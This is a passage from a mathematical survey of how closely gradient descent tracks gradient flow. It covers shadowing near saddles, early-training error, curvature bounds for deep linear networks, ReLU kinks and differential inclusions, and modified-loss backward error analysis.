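The function φ is a ridge with its top at q₁ = 0. Its curvature is −a on both sides out to a distance of more than 10^13, where φ levels off at zero. The function φ̄ has its top near q₂ = −1. Its curvature is −a/2 from there to q₂ = 1, and −a beyond that until φ̄ also levels off. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue anywhere is −a, so m = a. Both runs start from the same weights, with q₁ between 0.5 and 1 and q₂ to the right of the top of φ̄ by at most e^{−12} ≈ 6 × 10^{−6}.

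Let u be the distance of q₂ from the top of φ̄. Until q₂ reaches 1, q₁ grows as e^{at} and u as e^{at/2} under the flow, so the ratio q₁/u² stays constant. A step of gradient descent multiplies q₁ by 1 + aη and u² by (1 + aη/2)² = 1 + aη + a²η²/4. The second factor is larger, so the ratio falls a little at every step. When q₂ reaches 1 under gradient descent, q₁ is smaller than it is at the same point under the flow, by a fraction of about 6aη.

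Beyond q₂ = 1 the curvature is −a in both directions. Gradient descent and the flow both move outward there along straight lines in the (q₁, q₂) plane. Because they entered this region at different points, their lines differ, and the distance between gradient descent and the flow grows as e^{at}. Running gradient descent for longer doesn't help, since its line never passes through the flow's position. The term 6aq₃² rules out large steps, for which gradient descent diverges in q₃.

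The formal result, Proposition 20, covers a range of final times T that one can make as long as desired by extending the second slope. If

η ≥ (10^14/a) × e^{−aT} × ε,

then *every* iterate of gradient descent, at whatever step, is more than ε away from θ(T). With a = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 60, gradient descent misses the flow's position for every η above about 9 × 10^{−15}. The proposition matches the corollary's factor e^{−mT} but not its constants. The starting points fill a small region of positive volume, so the failure doesn't depend on one exceptional start.

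However, the loss is artificial. The path descends a ridge more than 10^13 units long, and the curvature of q₁ stays at its most negative value throughout. For a neural network, the exponential factor depends on the curvature along the paths that training takes, which can be much milder than the worst value in the whole space.

### Shadowing

The bounds so far either start both runs from the same weights or treat a difference between the starts as a source of error. Orvieto and Lucchi instead let gradient descent start from slightly different weights if that keeps it closer to the flow. They sample the flow at times 0, η, 2η and so on, and ask whether some run of gradient descent stays within ε of the corresponding point at every step. If one does, it *shadows* the flow. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, where mathematicians use shadowing to show that an inexact computer simulation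 can still be close to some true trajectory.

The idea is easiest to see on the inverted bowl, where each gradient descent step amplifies earlier errors, so reversing the steps shrinks them. Suppose we start at the flow's final position and run gradient descent in reverse, which is possible when η < 1/β. The errors made along the way shrink, and the reversed run arrives close to the flow's starting point. Gradient descent run forward from there stays near the flow throughout and ends exactly at the flow's final position.

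At a saddle point, the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Orvieto and Lucchi treat the two groups separately. In the upward directions, gradient descent starts from the same coordinates as the flow. In the downward directions, it starts from the coordinates that the reversed run produces.

For f = ½x² − ½y² with a start at x = 1, y = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the flow reaches y = 0.995 by t = 4.6, but gradient descent reaches only 0.802, a gap of 0.19. If gradient descent starts at y = 0.0124 instead, it also ends at 0.995, and its y value stays within 0.018 of the original flow throughout. Likewise, the gradient descent run from y = 0.01, which is the one actually carried out, closely follows the flow from y = 0.0081.

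Their formal result for quadratic saddles requires that no Hessian eigenvalue lies between −κ and α, for some positive κ and α. If the gradients along the flow are at most G, then a step of at most

min{ αε/(βG), κε/(2βG), 1/β }

is enough for some run of gradient descent to stay within ε of the flow. There is no factor e^{mT} in this condition. The bound G still hides some growth, though, because the gradient increases as the weights move away from the saddle. On the inverted bowl at t = 10 with η = 0.01, starting gradient descent at 1.051x₀ reduces the largest gap from 1,067x₀ to about 40x₀. That is still large, because by then the gradient itself is 22,026x₀. Shadowing removes the exponential factor when the gradients stay moderate, for example when training leaves a saddle and soon reaches a valley.

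The result also holds for losses that are not exactly quadratic. One can add a perturbation φ that has zero gradient at the saddle and smoothness constant B, as long as 4B is less than both α and κ/2. The allowed step size falls to

η ≤ ε(min{κ/2, α} − 4B)/(2βG).

A run that starts near a saddle and ends in a strongly convex valley needs both results, one for each part. In between, some eigenvalue of the Hessian must pass through zero, and neither result covers those steps. Orvieto and Lucchi argue that the error grows only slowly there, as it does for convex losses. They cite an earlier proof that the results for the separate parts can be combined if the number of negative eigenvalues never increases along the path. In their test on the Hosaki function, a standard two-variable test problem with several minima, the error behaved irregularly during this transition, around the tenth step.

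The theorem is hard to apply to neural networks mainly because it requires that no Hessian eigenvalue be near zero. Even the two-weight network violates this requirement, since its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the curve of minima xy = 1, where the loss is constant.

Orvieto and Lucchi's experiment avoids such flat directions. They trained a linear classifier with 785 weights to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 10,000 MNIST images. The loss was non-convex, but it included a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which adds λ to every Hessian eigenvalue. They simulated gradient flow with a much more accurate solver and compared it with gradient descent from the same random starting weights.

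With a large λ, the gap grew quickly in the first steps, when the gradients were large, and then shrank to zero. With a small λ, it stayed bounded but took longer to shrink. In a separate test with λ = 0.005, the gap was proportional to the step size and did not depend on the number of steps, as the strongly convex bound predicts. The experiment supports the claim that errors shrink near a minimum. Because both runs started from the same weights, it doesn't test the shifted starts that shadowing needs near a saddle.

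## How does the smoothness of the loss near the initial weights affect the error?

In Orvieto and Lucchi's experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow grew fastest in the first steps, when the gradients were large. Elkabetz and Cohen's step size condition helps explain this. Its constants only have to hold in a tube around the flow. In a short run, this tube covers little more than the area around the initial weights, so steep regions of the loss elsewhere have no effect.

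The double well f = ¼(x² − 1)² has no finite β over the whole line, but the flow from x = 2 to the minimum at x = 1 stays in a region where β is finite. With ε = 0.1, the tube reaches up to x = 2.1, where β = 12.2 and G = 7.2, so new error enters at a rate of at most ηβG = 88η per unit of training time. By t = 0.45, which is 45 steps at η = 0.01, the flow has reached x = 1.2. After that, β = 4.1 and G = 0.9 are large enough, and the rate is at most 3.7η.

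Elkabetz and Cohen's condition uses the largest β and G of the whole run, so those 45 steps determine the allowed step size for all the others. The condition is based on the Fundamental Theorem, which is more flexible because its defect δ(t) can change with time.

The start is not always the worst place, however. Along the flow, the squared norm of the gradient changes at the rate

d‖∇f‖²/dt = −2∇fᵀH∇f,

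so the gradient shrinks where the loss curves upward along it and grows where the loss curves downward. On a convex loss, such as that of Tsiolis and colleagues, it is therefore largest at the start, but on a non-convex loss it may peak much later.

### An experiment on the first hundred steps

Miyagawa measured the error on MNIST for a small neural network with three linear layers. A swish activation, which resembles ReLU but has no kink, follows the first layer. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, follows the second. A softmax turns the third layer's output into probabilities for the ten digits.

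Miyagawa computed every gradient on all 60,000 training images in 64-bit arithmetic. The training also used weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero by adding λθ to the gradient, so the total gradient is g = ∇f + λθ. To simulate gradient flow, Miyagawa ran gradient descent with η = 0.00001 for up to 5 million steps, a training time of 50. By the rule that the error is proportional to η, this run is about 1,000 times closer to the true flow than a run with η = 0.01.

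With weight decay, Miyagawa's sum of the local truncation errors becomes

θ(kη) − θ_k ≈ (η²/2) Σ (H + λI)g,

with one term for each step, evaluated at the flow's position at the start of that step.

Most of the error arose in the first 100 steps, which cover a training time of 1 at η = 0.01. With λ = 0.01, most of the mismatch between the predicted and the measured error also arose in those steps. When Miyagawa restarted the sum at step 100 from the measured error, the sum stayed much closer to the measurements. The plots come from one random seed, but Miyagawa reports similar results with other seeds.

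Miyagawa attributes the large early errors to the random initial weights, which tend to lie where the loss is less smooth.

The formula can be simplified further. The vector (H + λI)g is the acceleration of the flow, and adding up acceleration over time gives the change in velocity. For small steps, the sum is therefore

θ(t) − θ_k ≈ (η/2)[g(θ_0) − g(θ(t))],

half the step size times the change in the gradient since the start. Once the gradient has become small, the predicted error levels off at half the length of the first step, however long the run continues. The formula thus puts most of the error in the first 100 steps whenever most of the change in the gradient happens by t = 1.

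### What the formula leaves out

As the quadratic loss f = ½θ² showed, the formula can greatly overestimate the error at a fixed training time, because it leaves out how each step changes the error from earlier steps. For a fixed number of steps, the overestimate is much smaller.

If we take 10 steps on the bowl from θ = 1 with η = 0.01, the formula gives 0.00048 and the true error is 0.00046. Their ratio approaches 1 as η shrinks with the number of steps fixed. If we instead stop at t = 1, which takes 100 steps at η = 0.01, the formula gives 0.0032 and the true error is 0.0018. With t fixed, the formula stays too large however small η is. In a direction of constant curvature h, it is too large by a factor that approaches (e^{ht} − 1)/(ht) as η goes to zero, which is 1.7 at ht = 1 and 29 at ht = 5.

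Results about discretization error therefore need to specify which of the two is fixed. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), for example, limits its theorem on a corrected flow to "a fixed iteration horizon".

Where the loss curves downward, the formula underestimates the error instead. In the double well, a flow that starts near the top of the bump, at x = 0.01, is fastest at x = 0.58, which it reaches at t = 4.26. With η = 0.01, the leading-order error there is about 0.0070, while Miyagawa's formula gives 0.0019 because it leaves out the growth of early errors on the bump. The step size condition that Miyagawa derives from the formula amounts to requiring that ½ηt times the largest value of ‖H∇f‖ along the flow be less than the tolerance ε. For this run that expression is only 0.0042, so if ε is between 0.0042 and 0.0070, η = 0.01 satisfies the condition even though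 the error exceeds ε.

### Why the early error did not fade

In Miyagawa's network, the measured error stayed close to the formula's prediction after the first 100 steps. The later steps therefore can't have removed much of the early error, although they would have on a bowl-shaped loss. This is probably because much of the error lay in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and gradient descent and gradient flow move closer together only in directions where the loss curves upward.

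Multiplying all the weights of the network's second linear layer by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because batch normalization undoes the change. The gradient for this layer is therefore perpendicular to the layer's weight vector. Ignoring weight decay, gradient flow keeps the length of this vector constant, while each step of gradient descent increases its squared length by η² times the squared norm of the layer's gradient, by Pythagoras' theorem.

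The excess in squared length is largest when the gradients are large. Only weight decay reduces it, at a rate of 2λ, or about 2% per unit of training time when λ = 0.01.

The two-weight network with loss ½(xy − 1)² shows the same effect. Starting from x = 2, y = 1, gradient flow keeps x² − y² at 3, while gradient descent with η = 0.01 lowers it by about 0.1%. About nine-tenths of this drift happens in the first 28 steps, while the prediction is still far from its target. Both runs then settle on the curve of minima xy = 1, about 0.0009 apart, and the gap remains because the loss is constant along the curve.

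Miyagawa's formula predicts a final gap of 0.011 for this run, about 13 times the actual gap, so a flat valley preserves only part of the early error. For the formula to match the measurements on Miyagawa's network as well as it did, nearly all of the error there must have been in directions with little curvature, or errors of opposite kinds must have canceled. We can't distinguish these explanations from the experiment because it compares only the lengths of the predicted and measured errors.

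Flat directions are common in models with many layers. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyzes the Hessian of deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. The Hessian's eigenvalues fall into a dominant group, a bulk, and a group that is exactly zero.

### Sharpness and the size of H∇f

For standard networks, sharpness often rises as training proceeds. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, which is called progressive sharpening. A large early error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the loss is sharpest at the start.

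The two observations are compatible because the local truncation error depends on H∇f. A network can start with moderate curvature and a large gradient, and end with high curvature and almost no gradient.

Sharpness determines whether the steps are stable, while ‖H∇f‖ determines how much new error each step adds, so a run can be stable and still be some distance from the flow. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with many step sizes and compared them with an accurate simulation of gradient flow. With small step sizes, gradient descent ended with nearly the same sharpness and weight norm as the flow, but its distance from the flow was not always negligible.

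### Starting near zero

For non-convex losses, the bound on the step size depends exponentially on the most negative curvature near the flow. The bound could therefore be very small for neural networks, where the curvature can be arbitrarily negative. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that the curvature has no lower limit for linear networks with at least three layers, unless a network that always outputs zero already has the lowest possible loss.

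The simplest example has three layers with one weight each, x, y and z, and the loss f = ½(xyz − 1)². At the point (M, 0, 0), the output is zero and the loss is ½ for every M. But the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is −M, because changing y by a and z by b changes the output by Mab.

Elkabetz and Cohen show that gradient flow from a small start stays away from such points. Let W = W_n⋯W_1 be the product of the n weight matrices. In a linear network the loss depends on the weights only through this product, so f(θ) = φ(W), and for the usual loss functions φ is convex. Their Lemma 5 splits the curvature of f in any direction into two parts:

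- The *convex part* is the curvature of φ along the change in W that one gets by changing one layer at a time. It is never negative.
- The *interaction part* comes from changing two layers at once. It is proportional to ∇φ(W) and can have either sign.

All the negative curvature therefore comes from the interaction part, which disappears at a global minimum, where ∇φ(W) = 0. From this they derive a limit on how negative the lowest eigenvalue can be:

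λ_min ≥ −(n − 1) √min(d_0, d_n) ‖∇φ(W)‖ P,

where d_0 and d_n are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and P is the largest product of the norms of any n − 2 layers. At (M, 0, 0) this gives −2M. The trouble comes from P, which can be huge even when W is zero.

Gradient flow keeps P under control through a conservation law. For each pair of neighboring layers, the matrix

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

stays constant along the flow. This is the matrix version of x² − y² in the two-weight network. When all these matrices are zero, the layers are *balanced*, and they remain balanced forever. When the initial weights are close to zero, the matrices are close to zero too, and they stay that way even after the weights have grown.

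Balanced layers all have the same nonzero singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions. So each layer has norm ‖W‖^{1/n}, and P is ‖W‖^{1−2/n}. One layer can't become large while the others remain at zero, as they would have to at (M, 0, 0). This leads to Elkabetz and Cohen's Proposition 8. If the vector of all initial weights has norm at most ε, and ε ≤ 1/(2n), then everywhere along the flow

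λ_min ≥ −(n − 1) √min(d_0, d_n) ‖∇φ(W)‖ ‖W‖^{1−2/n} − cε^{1−2/n}.

The last term accounts for initial weights that are not exactly balanced. Its factor c depends on ∇φ and on the layer sizes. With three layers, ε^{1−2/n} is the cube root of ε, so making the initial weights a thousand times smaller makes this power only ten times smaller.

The main term is small at the start, when ‖W‖ is small, and at the end, when ∇φ is small. Elkabetz and Cohen therefore call the path "roughly convex". In the three-weight network, a balanced start means x = y = z = w, and the flow takes w from near 0 up to 1. The lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −0.20 at w = 0.1, falls to a minimum of −0.70 at w = 0.46, and is no longer negative beyond w = 0.74.

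This example is less special than it looks. In the model of *Depth, Not Data*, gradient descent from balanced weights changes only the singular values of each layer. In a network with L layers, each of these values follows the update

w → w − η(w^{2L−1} − w^{L−1}),

which for L = 3 is exactly gradient descent on the three-weight network with equal weights.

### How much the early errors can grow

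The growth factor in the Fundamental Theorem is e^{A}, where A is the integral of m over time. In the three-weight network, we can compute A along the flow by taking m to be minus the lowest eigenvalue while that eigenvalue is negative. The factor then equals the highest speed of the flow divided by its initial speed, which is 33 for a start at w = 0.1. Setting m = 0.70 for the whole run would give e^{0.7T}, which is above 1,000 at T = 10.

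Elkabetz and Cohen prove a bound of this kind for deep linear networks with a single output and squared loss. They assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning transformed so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the best linear predictor has norm 1. The initial weights must be balanced, and their product W_0 must have a norm between 0 and 0.2 and must not point exactly away from the best predictor.

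For a tube of radius ε ≤ 1/(2n), they obtain β = 16n and G = 6√n, however long the run is. They also bound A by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to tε, so a tighter tolerance makes it small. The other doesn't depend on time. If W_0 points at least partly toward the best predictor, this second term contributes a factor of at most

n²e^{5(n−1)}/‖W_0‖²

to the growth.

For the three-weight network started at w = 0.1, ‖W_0‖ is 0.001 and this factor is 2 × 10^11, compared with 33 for the flow itself. The bound is very loose, but it doesn't grow exponentially with the training time. It is weaker for smaller initial weights, because it increases as 1/‖W_0‖².

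Elkabetz and Cohen prove similar curvature bounds for convolutional networks and for networks with ReLU-type activations, though for ReLU-type activations the bounds hold only within regions where the loss has no kinks. All of their results require a *homogeneous* activation, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Miyagawa's network uses Swish, which isn't homogeneous, so the results don't apply to it.

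### What larger initial weights lose

The condition ε ≤ 1/(2n) is strict because ε limits the norm of all the weights together. Elkabetz and Cohen describe the standard Xavier initialization used in their experiments as near zero. For a 50-by-50 layer, it draws weights with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the layer's 2,500 weights together have a norm of about 7. For a three-layer network, Proposition 8 requires the norm of all the network's weights to be at most 1/6.

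The table shows how the three-weight network changes as its initial weights grow. For four balanced sets of initial weights, it lists values at the start of the run and, in the last column, the largest gap between gradient descent and the flow over the whole run, computed from the leading-order formula for small η.

| Each initial weight | Sharpness | Lowest eigenvalue | ‖∇f‖ | ‖H∇f‖ | Largest gap |
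|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.017 | 0.0035 | 0.98η |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.11η |
| 1.5 | 22 | −3.6 | 9.3 | 207 | 1.7η |
| 2 | 76 | −14 | 48 | 3,690 | 8.9η |

The initial ‖H∇f‖ is about a million times as large when w starts at 2 as when it starts at 0.1. Starting at 2, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow peaks at t = 0.02, an extreme case of Miyagawa's observation that the error arises early. Starting at 0.1, almost nothing happens at first. The sharpness then rises from 0.10 to 3 on the way to the minimum, and ‖H∇f‖ peaks at 0.57 close to the end, when w is about 0.91.

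A smaller start can also increase the error. Starting at 0.1 gives a gap about nine times as large as starting at 0.5, because the flow stays longer near the saddle at zero and amplifies the small errors made there. The gap depends on the initial speed only through a logarithm, so an even smaller start would increase it only slowly.

Experiments on ordinary networks also show that large initial weights raise early curvature. When Matveev and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 5 or 10, sharpness was highest at the start of training, the reverse of progressive sharpening, and training became unstable.

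*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for the size of the effect in deep linear networks. It measures sharpness by adding up the curvature over all directions instead of taking the largest eigenvalue. For D layers of width d whose weights have variance σ², the average of this measure over random initial weights is

D × d_y × Tr(Σ_x) × (dσ²)^{D−1},

where d_y is the number of outputs and Tr(Σ_x) is the total variance of the inputs. With the common choice σ² = 1/d, the last factor is 1 and the width drops out. Multiplying all the initial weights by c multiplies the measure by c^{2(D−1)}. With three layers, that is a factor of 625 for c = 5 and 10,000 for c = 10.

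Larger random initial weights are also less balanced. The differences between neighboring layers are no longer small, and the flow preserves them throughout the run. Elkabetz and Cohen allow for slightly unbalanced weights by comparing gradient descent with the flow from a nearby balanced point. The distance between the two starting points counts as an initial error, which can grow by the factor e^{A}. To stay within 0.01 of the flow in the three-weight network, the starting points would have to be within 0.0003 of each other if the factor is 33, and within 5 × 10^{−14} under the proven bound.

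## What happens where the loss has kinks, as in ReLU networks?

Elkabetz and Cohen's curvature bounds for ReLU networks hold only inside regions where the loss has no kinks. A training run usually passes through many such regions, so we also need to know what happens at their borders.

### Activation boundaries

A first-layer ReLU unit with weight vector w outputs max(0, wᵀx) for a training example x. The weights with wᵀx = 0 form a hyperplane in weight space, called the *activation boundary* of that unit and example. The unit is on for the example on one side of the boundary and off on the other. Each unit has one boundary per example, so 50 units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST produce 3 million hyperplanes. In deeper layers, the input to a unit also depends on the earlier weights, which makes the boundaries curved.

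The loss is continuous across a boundary, but its gradient can jump. Suppose the unit feeds the network's output through a weight a, and let r be the derivative of the example's loss with respect to that output. With n training examples, this example contributes rax/n to the gradient with respect to w when the unit is on and nothing when it is off, so the gradient jumps by |ra|‖x‖/n.

Two points on opposite sides of a kink can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite smoothness constant β covers both. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) points out that this happens even when the loss function itself is smooth. Measuring the Hessian at the iterates does not reveal the problem, because the Hessian is finite on each side of the kink.

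### The error of a step that crosses a boundary

Suppose that the flow reaches a boundary at a time s after the start of a step and continues through it. Gradient descent uses the old gradient g₁ for the whole step, while the flow switches to the new gradient g₂ at the boundary. Up to terms of order η²,

flow minus step = (η − s)(g₁ − g₂).

When a gradient descent step crosses a kink, the local truncation error is of order η, compared with η² on a smooth loss. For example, f(x) = max(x, 2x) has slope 2 to the right of zero and slope 1 to the left. From x = 0.1 with η = 0.1, gradient descent moves to −0.1. The flow crosses zero at t = 0.05 and only reaches −0.05 by t = 0.1.

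If the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere within the step, the average error is ½η‖g₁ − g₂‖. A smooth stretch of training also adds an error of about ½η times the change in the gradient, so a jump in the gradient adds about as much error as an equal change spread over many steps. When the number of training examples n is large, each jump is of order 1/n, and crossing many boundaries has much the same effect as ordinary curvature.

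A crossing also changes the error that already exists. Because the loss is continuous, the gradients on the two sides have the same component along the boundary and differ only in the perpendicular component. Suppose the flow approaches the boundary at perpendicular speed p and leaves it at perpendicular speed q. Two paths that arrive one behind the other, a distance δ apart, cross at times δ/p apart, and once both have crossed, they are qδ/p apart. To leading order, the crossing therefore multiplies the perpendicular part of the error by q/p and leaves the rest unchanged.

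So if the flow crosses a fixed number of boundaries by time t, each at a nonzero speed p, the global error is still of order η. But the constant can be large, because a crossing with p = 0.1 and q = 1 makes the perpendicular error ten times larger.

Elkabetz and Cohen apply their theorem for smooth losses within regions of weight space where, for each example, every ReLU unit multiplies its input by a fixed factor of 0 or 1. The loss is twice differentiable within each region, and the regions cover all of weight space except a set of zero volume. This "piecewise characterization" does not cover trajectories that cross from one region to another. Elkabetz and Cohen write that they know of no version of the Fundamental Theorem for flows on a loss with kinks.

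The regions are very small, though. For example, a first layer with 784 inputs, 50 units and Xavier initial weights has 3 million boundaries for MNIST, and about 50,000 of them pass within 0.001 of the starting point. Even a tube of radius 0.001 around the flow therefore spans many regions from the start, so the theorem does not apply to the tube as a whole.

### Sliding along a kink

A clean crossing is impossible if the gradients on both sides push the weights toward the boundary. Consider

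f(x, y) = max(3x, −x) + ½y²,

which has a V-shaped valley along x = 0. With η = 0.01 and a start at x = 0.005, gradient descent moves x to −0.025, −0.015, −0.005 and back to 0.005, and then repeats this cycle forever. Meanwhile y shrinks smoothly toward zero. Gradient flow reaches x = 0 and slides along the bottom of the valley.

At x = 0 the gradient does not exist, so the equation dθ/dt = −∇f(θ) does not define how the flow should move there. The zigzag suggests that the flow should stay at 0, because in each cycle gradient descent takes one step with slope 3 and three with slope −1, and these slopes average to zero.

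The *Clarke subdifferential* ∂f(θ) makes this precise. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, use the standard definition: take all the limits of gradients ∇f(θ_n) along sequences of points θ_n that approach θ and at which f is differentiable, and then add all weighted averages of those limits. On the valley floor, ∂f contains every vector (c, y) with c between −1 and 3. Where the gradient is continuous, ∂f contains only the gradient. Gradient flow then means any curve with

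dθ/dt ∈ −∂f(θ) for almost every t.

This is a *differential inclusion*, an equation that allows a set of velocities at each point. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) quotes a theorem of Aubin and Cellina that guarantees that a solution exists for at least a short time.

One could choose a single value for the derivative of ReLU at zero, as software does, rather than a set of values. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (2022) shows that, for squared loss and orthogonal inputs, the flow then has a solution for all time only if that value is 0.

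The loss f(w) = ½(max(0, w) + 1)² shows why. From a positive start, the flow brings w down to 0, and for negative w the gradient is zero. If the ReLU's derivative at zero were positive, the flow would have to keep moving at w = 0 but stop as soon as w became negative, which no curve can do. If the derivative is 0, the flow stops at w = 0. Gradient descent overshoots zero by up to η and stays at that negative value because the unit is off.

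### Why there may be more than one flow

Changing the target in this example from −1 to 1 gives f(w) = ½(max(0, w) − 1)². The slope is 0 to the left of w = 0 and −1 just to the right, so at w = 0 the inclusion allows any velocity from 0 to 1. One solution starting at w = 0 stays there forever. Another is w(t) = 1 − e^{−t}, along which the loss tends to zero. Others stay at w = 0 for an arbitrary time and then follow the same curve.

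*On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gives an example of this kind, with one ReLU unit and one data point. The loss is constant along one solution and decays to zero along another. Both solutions are limits of gradient flows for smoothed versions of ReLU that differ only in their slope at zero, so smoothing the kink doesn't determine which solution is right.

In the one-weight example, gradient descent with the usual derivative of 0 at the kink stays at w = 0 for every step size if it starts there, but converges to 1 if it starts at w = 10^{−10}. Reducing the step size therefore does not bring the run from w = 0 any closer to the moving solution.

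Lyu and colleagues note that the flow can branch this way at a ridge when the loss is neither smooth nor convex. The crossing speeds here are p = 0 and q = 1, so the factor q/p is infinite. Near such a point, q/p is finite but can be very large.

Averaging over a continuous distribution of inputs can remove the problem by spreading out the boundaries. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* mentions this remedy for sufficiently regular data distributions. The uniqueness proof in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* also relies on smoothness. Apart from units that the paper classes as degenerate, the generalized gradient is locally Lipschitz, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem applies.

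### A bound for convex losses

For a convex loss whose gradients have norm at most G, we can bound the error without any β. Let θ̄ be the polygon that joins the iterates, g_k the gradient that gradient descent uses at θ_k, and −u the velocity of the flow. During step k, the squared distance D = ‖θ̄ − θ‖² changes at the rate

dD/dt = −2(θ_k − θ)·(g_k − u) − 2(θ̄ − θ_k)·(g_k − u).

For a convex loss, (θ_k − θ)·(g_k − u) is never negative, so the first term can only reduce D. In the second term, θ̄ is at most ηG from θ_k and the two gradients differ by at most 2G, so the term is at most 4ηG². Both runs start from the same weights, which gives D ≤ 4ηG²t and therefore

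‖θ_k − θ(kη)‖ ≤ 2G√(ηt), with t = kη.

The error bound is now of order √η instead of η, so making it 10 times smaller takes steps 100 times smaller. With G = 1, the bound guarantees that gradient descent stays within 0.01 of the flow up to t = 100 if η ≤ 2.5 × 10^{−7}, which takes at least 400 million steps. For smooth convex losses with L = 1 and an initial gradient of norm 1, the corresponding bound gives the same guarantee if η ≤ 0.0002, which takes at least 500,000 steps.

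With many kinks, the error can come within a factor of three of the √η bound, although the zigzag in the V-shaped valley has an error of only order η. Let f be the largest of 1,000 weights, which all start almost equal, and let η = 0.01. Each step of gradient descent lowers only the weight that is currently largest, so after 500 steps it has lowered half of them by 0.01. In the same time, the flow slides along the kink where all the weights are equal and lowers each by 0.005. Every weight is therefore off by 0.005, and the total distance is 0.005 × √1000 ≈ 0.16, compared with a bound of 0.45.

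With d weights, the largest gap in this example is ½η√d, which is of order η for fixed d. If d grows as η shrinks, with d = 2t/η, the gap at time t is √(ηt/2), which matches the bound up to a constant. A better general bound would therefore have to depend on the number of weights, and modern networks usually have far more weights than training steps.

The proof fails for ReLU networks because their losses are not convex. Smooth downward curvature of at most m would only add a factor that grows exponentially with mt, as in the smooth theorem. But wherever ra is negative, the loss has a downward kink, where no finite m bounds the curvature.

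### Error bounds for differential inclusions

Numerical analysts have studied Euler's method for differential inclusions, but their results fit ReLU networks poorly. *The Forward Euler Scheme for Nonconvex Lipschitz Differential Inclusions* (2009) proves a global error of order η, assuming that the set of allowed velocities is a Lipschitz function of position. At a kink, this set jumps from a single velocity to a whole interval, so this assumption fails there.

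The later paper *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size* (2022) does allow jumps. It shows that for any tolerance and any final time, every run with a small enough constant step stays within the tolerance of *some* solution of the inclusion. It gives no rate in η, and where the flow branches, runs with different step sizes may follow different solutions.

*Stability of first-order methods in tame optimization* (2024) adds that it is "hopeless" to seek uniform convergence for a single run with a constant step size. In the valley, for example, the iterates zigzag forever, and the gap shrinks only if we start a new run with a smaller step.

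### What experiments show

Elkabetz and Cohen trained a three-layer ReLU network on MNIST with η = 0.001 and compared it with runs at 0.0005, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.00005. The distance between the runs was small compared with the distance they traveled from the initial weights. This is good evidence that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow for small steps on an easy task, although they compared only gradient descent runs and did not compute the flow itself.

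Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found more mixed results on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They simulated gradient flow with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four gradients per step. For networks with smooth activations, gradient descent stayed very close to the simulated flow until the sharpness reached 2/η. The same was true of a convolutional network with tanh activations and max-pooling, although max-pooling also creates kinks. For a fully connected ReLU network, however, the distance between gradient descent and the simulated flow grew noticeably from the start of training.

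Cohen and colleagues suggest that either the flow does not exist for this network or their step sizes were too large to follow it. A flow in Clarke's sense does exist, at least for a short time, so the second explanation seems more likely, unless the flow branches.

Some of the measured gap may also be the simulation's own error. When a Runge–Kutta method crosses a kink, its error is of the same order as its step, just like Euler's. At the start of training, the simulation's steps were between 0.5/sharpness and 1/sharpness, longer than many of the gradient descent steps in the comparison.

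In the same ReLU network, the loss began to rise and fall before the sharpness reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a quadratic approximation of the loss is poor even over very short distances, because a tiny change in the weights can switch some units on or off.

Kinks may also make central flows less accurate. These are differential equations for the averaged path of gradient descent when it oscillates at large step sizes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, warn that they may not work well on ReLU networks. As the activation was changed gradually from GeLU, which is smooth, to ReLU, the error in the weights grew faster, though the central flow still predicted the loss curve.

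For this reason, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) replaces ReLU with GeLU and max-pooling with average pooling in a VGG-11 image classifier before comparing it with a central flow. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* keeps ReLU, but its formulas for a two-layer network assume that no unit switches on or off for any example.

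## Can a corrected differential equation match gradient descent more closely?

The bounds so far show how small the steps must be for gradient descent to stay near a fixed flow. In *backward error analysis*, we instead fix the iterates, at whatever step size the training run uses, and look for a differential equation whose solution passes through them. The idea comes from James Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra around 1960, which treats a computed answer as the exact answer to a slightly different problem.

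### The first correction

Suppose we add an unknown correction of size η to gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇f − ηξ₀(θ).

A Taylor expansion gives the position after a time η:

θ(η) = θ − η∇f + η²(½H∇f − ξ₀) + O(η³).

Gradient descent has no η² term, so the bracket must be zero, which means ξ₀ = ½H∇f. The gradient of ‖∇f‖² is 2H∇f, so ξ₀ is also ¼∇‖∇f‖². The corrected equation is therefore itself a gradient flow, on the *modified loss*

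f̃ = f + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

One step of gradient descent differs from the original flow by order η², but from the flow on f̃ by order η³, so the global error at a fixed training time falls from order η to order η². Barrett and Dherin (2020) brought this result to deep learning in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. They named the extra term after its effect, since it penalizes steep regions without an explicit penalty in the loss.

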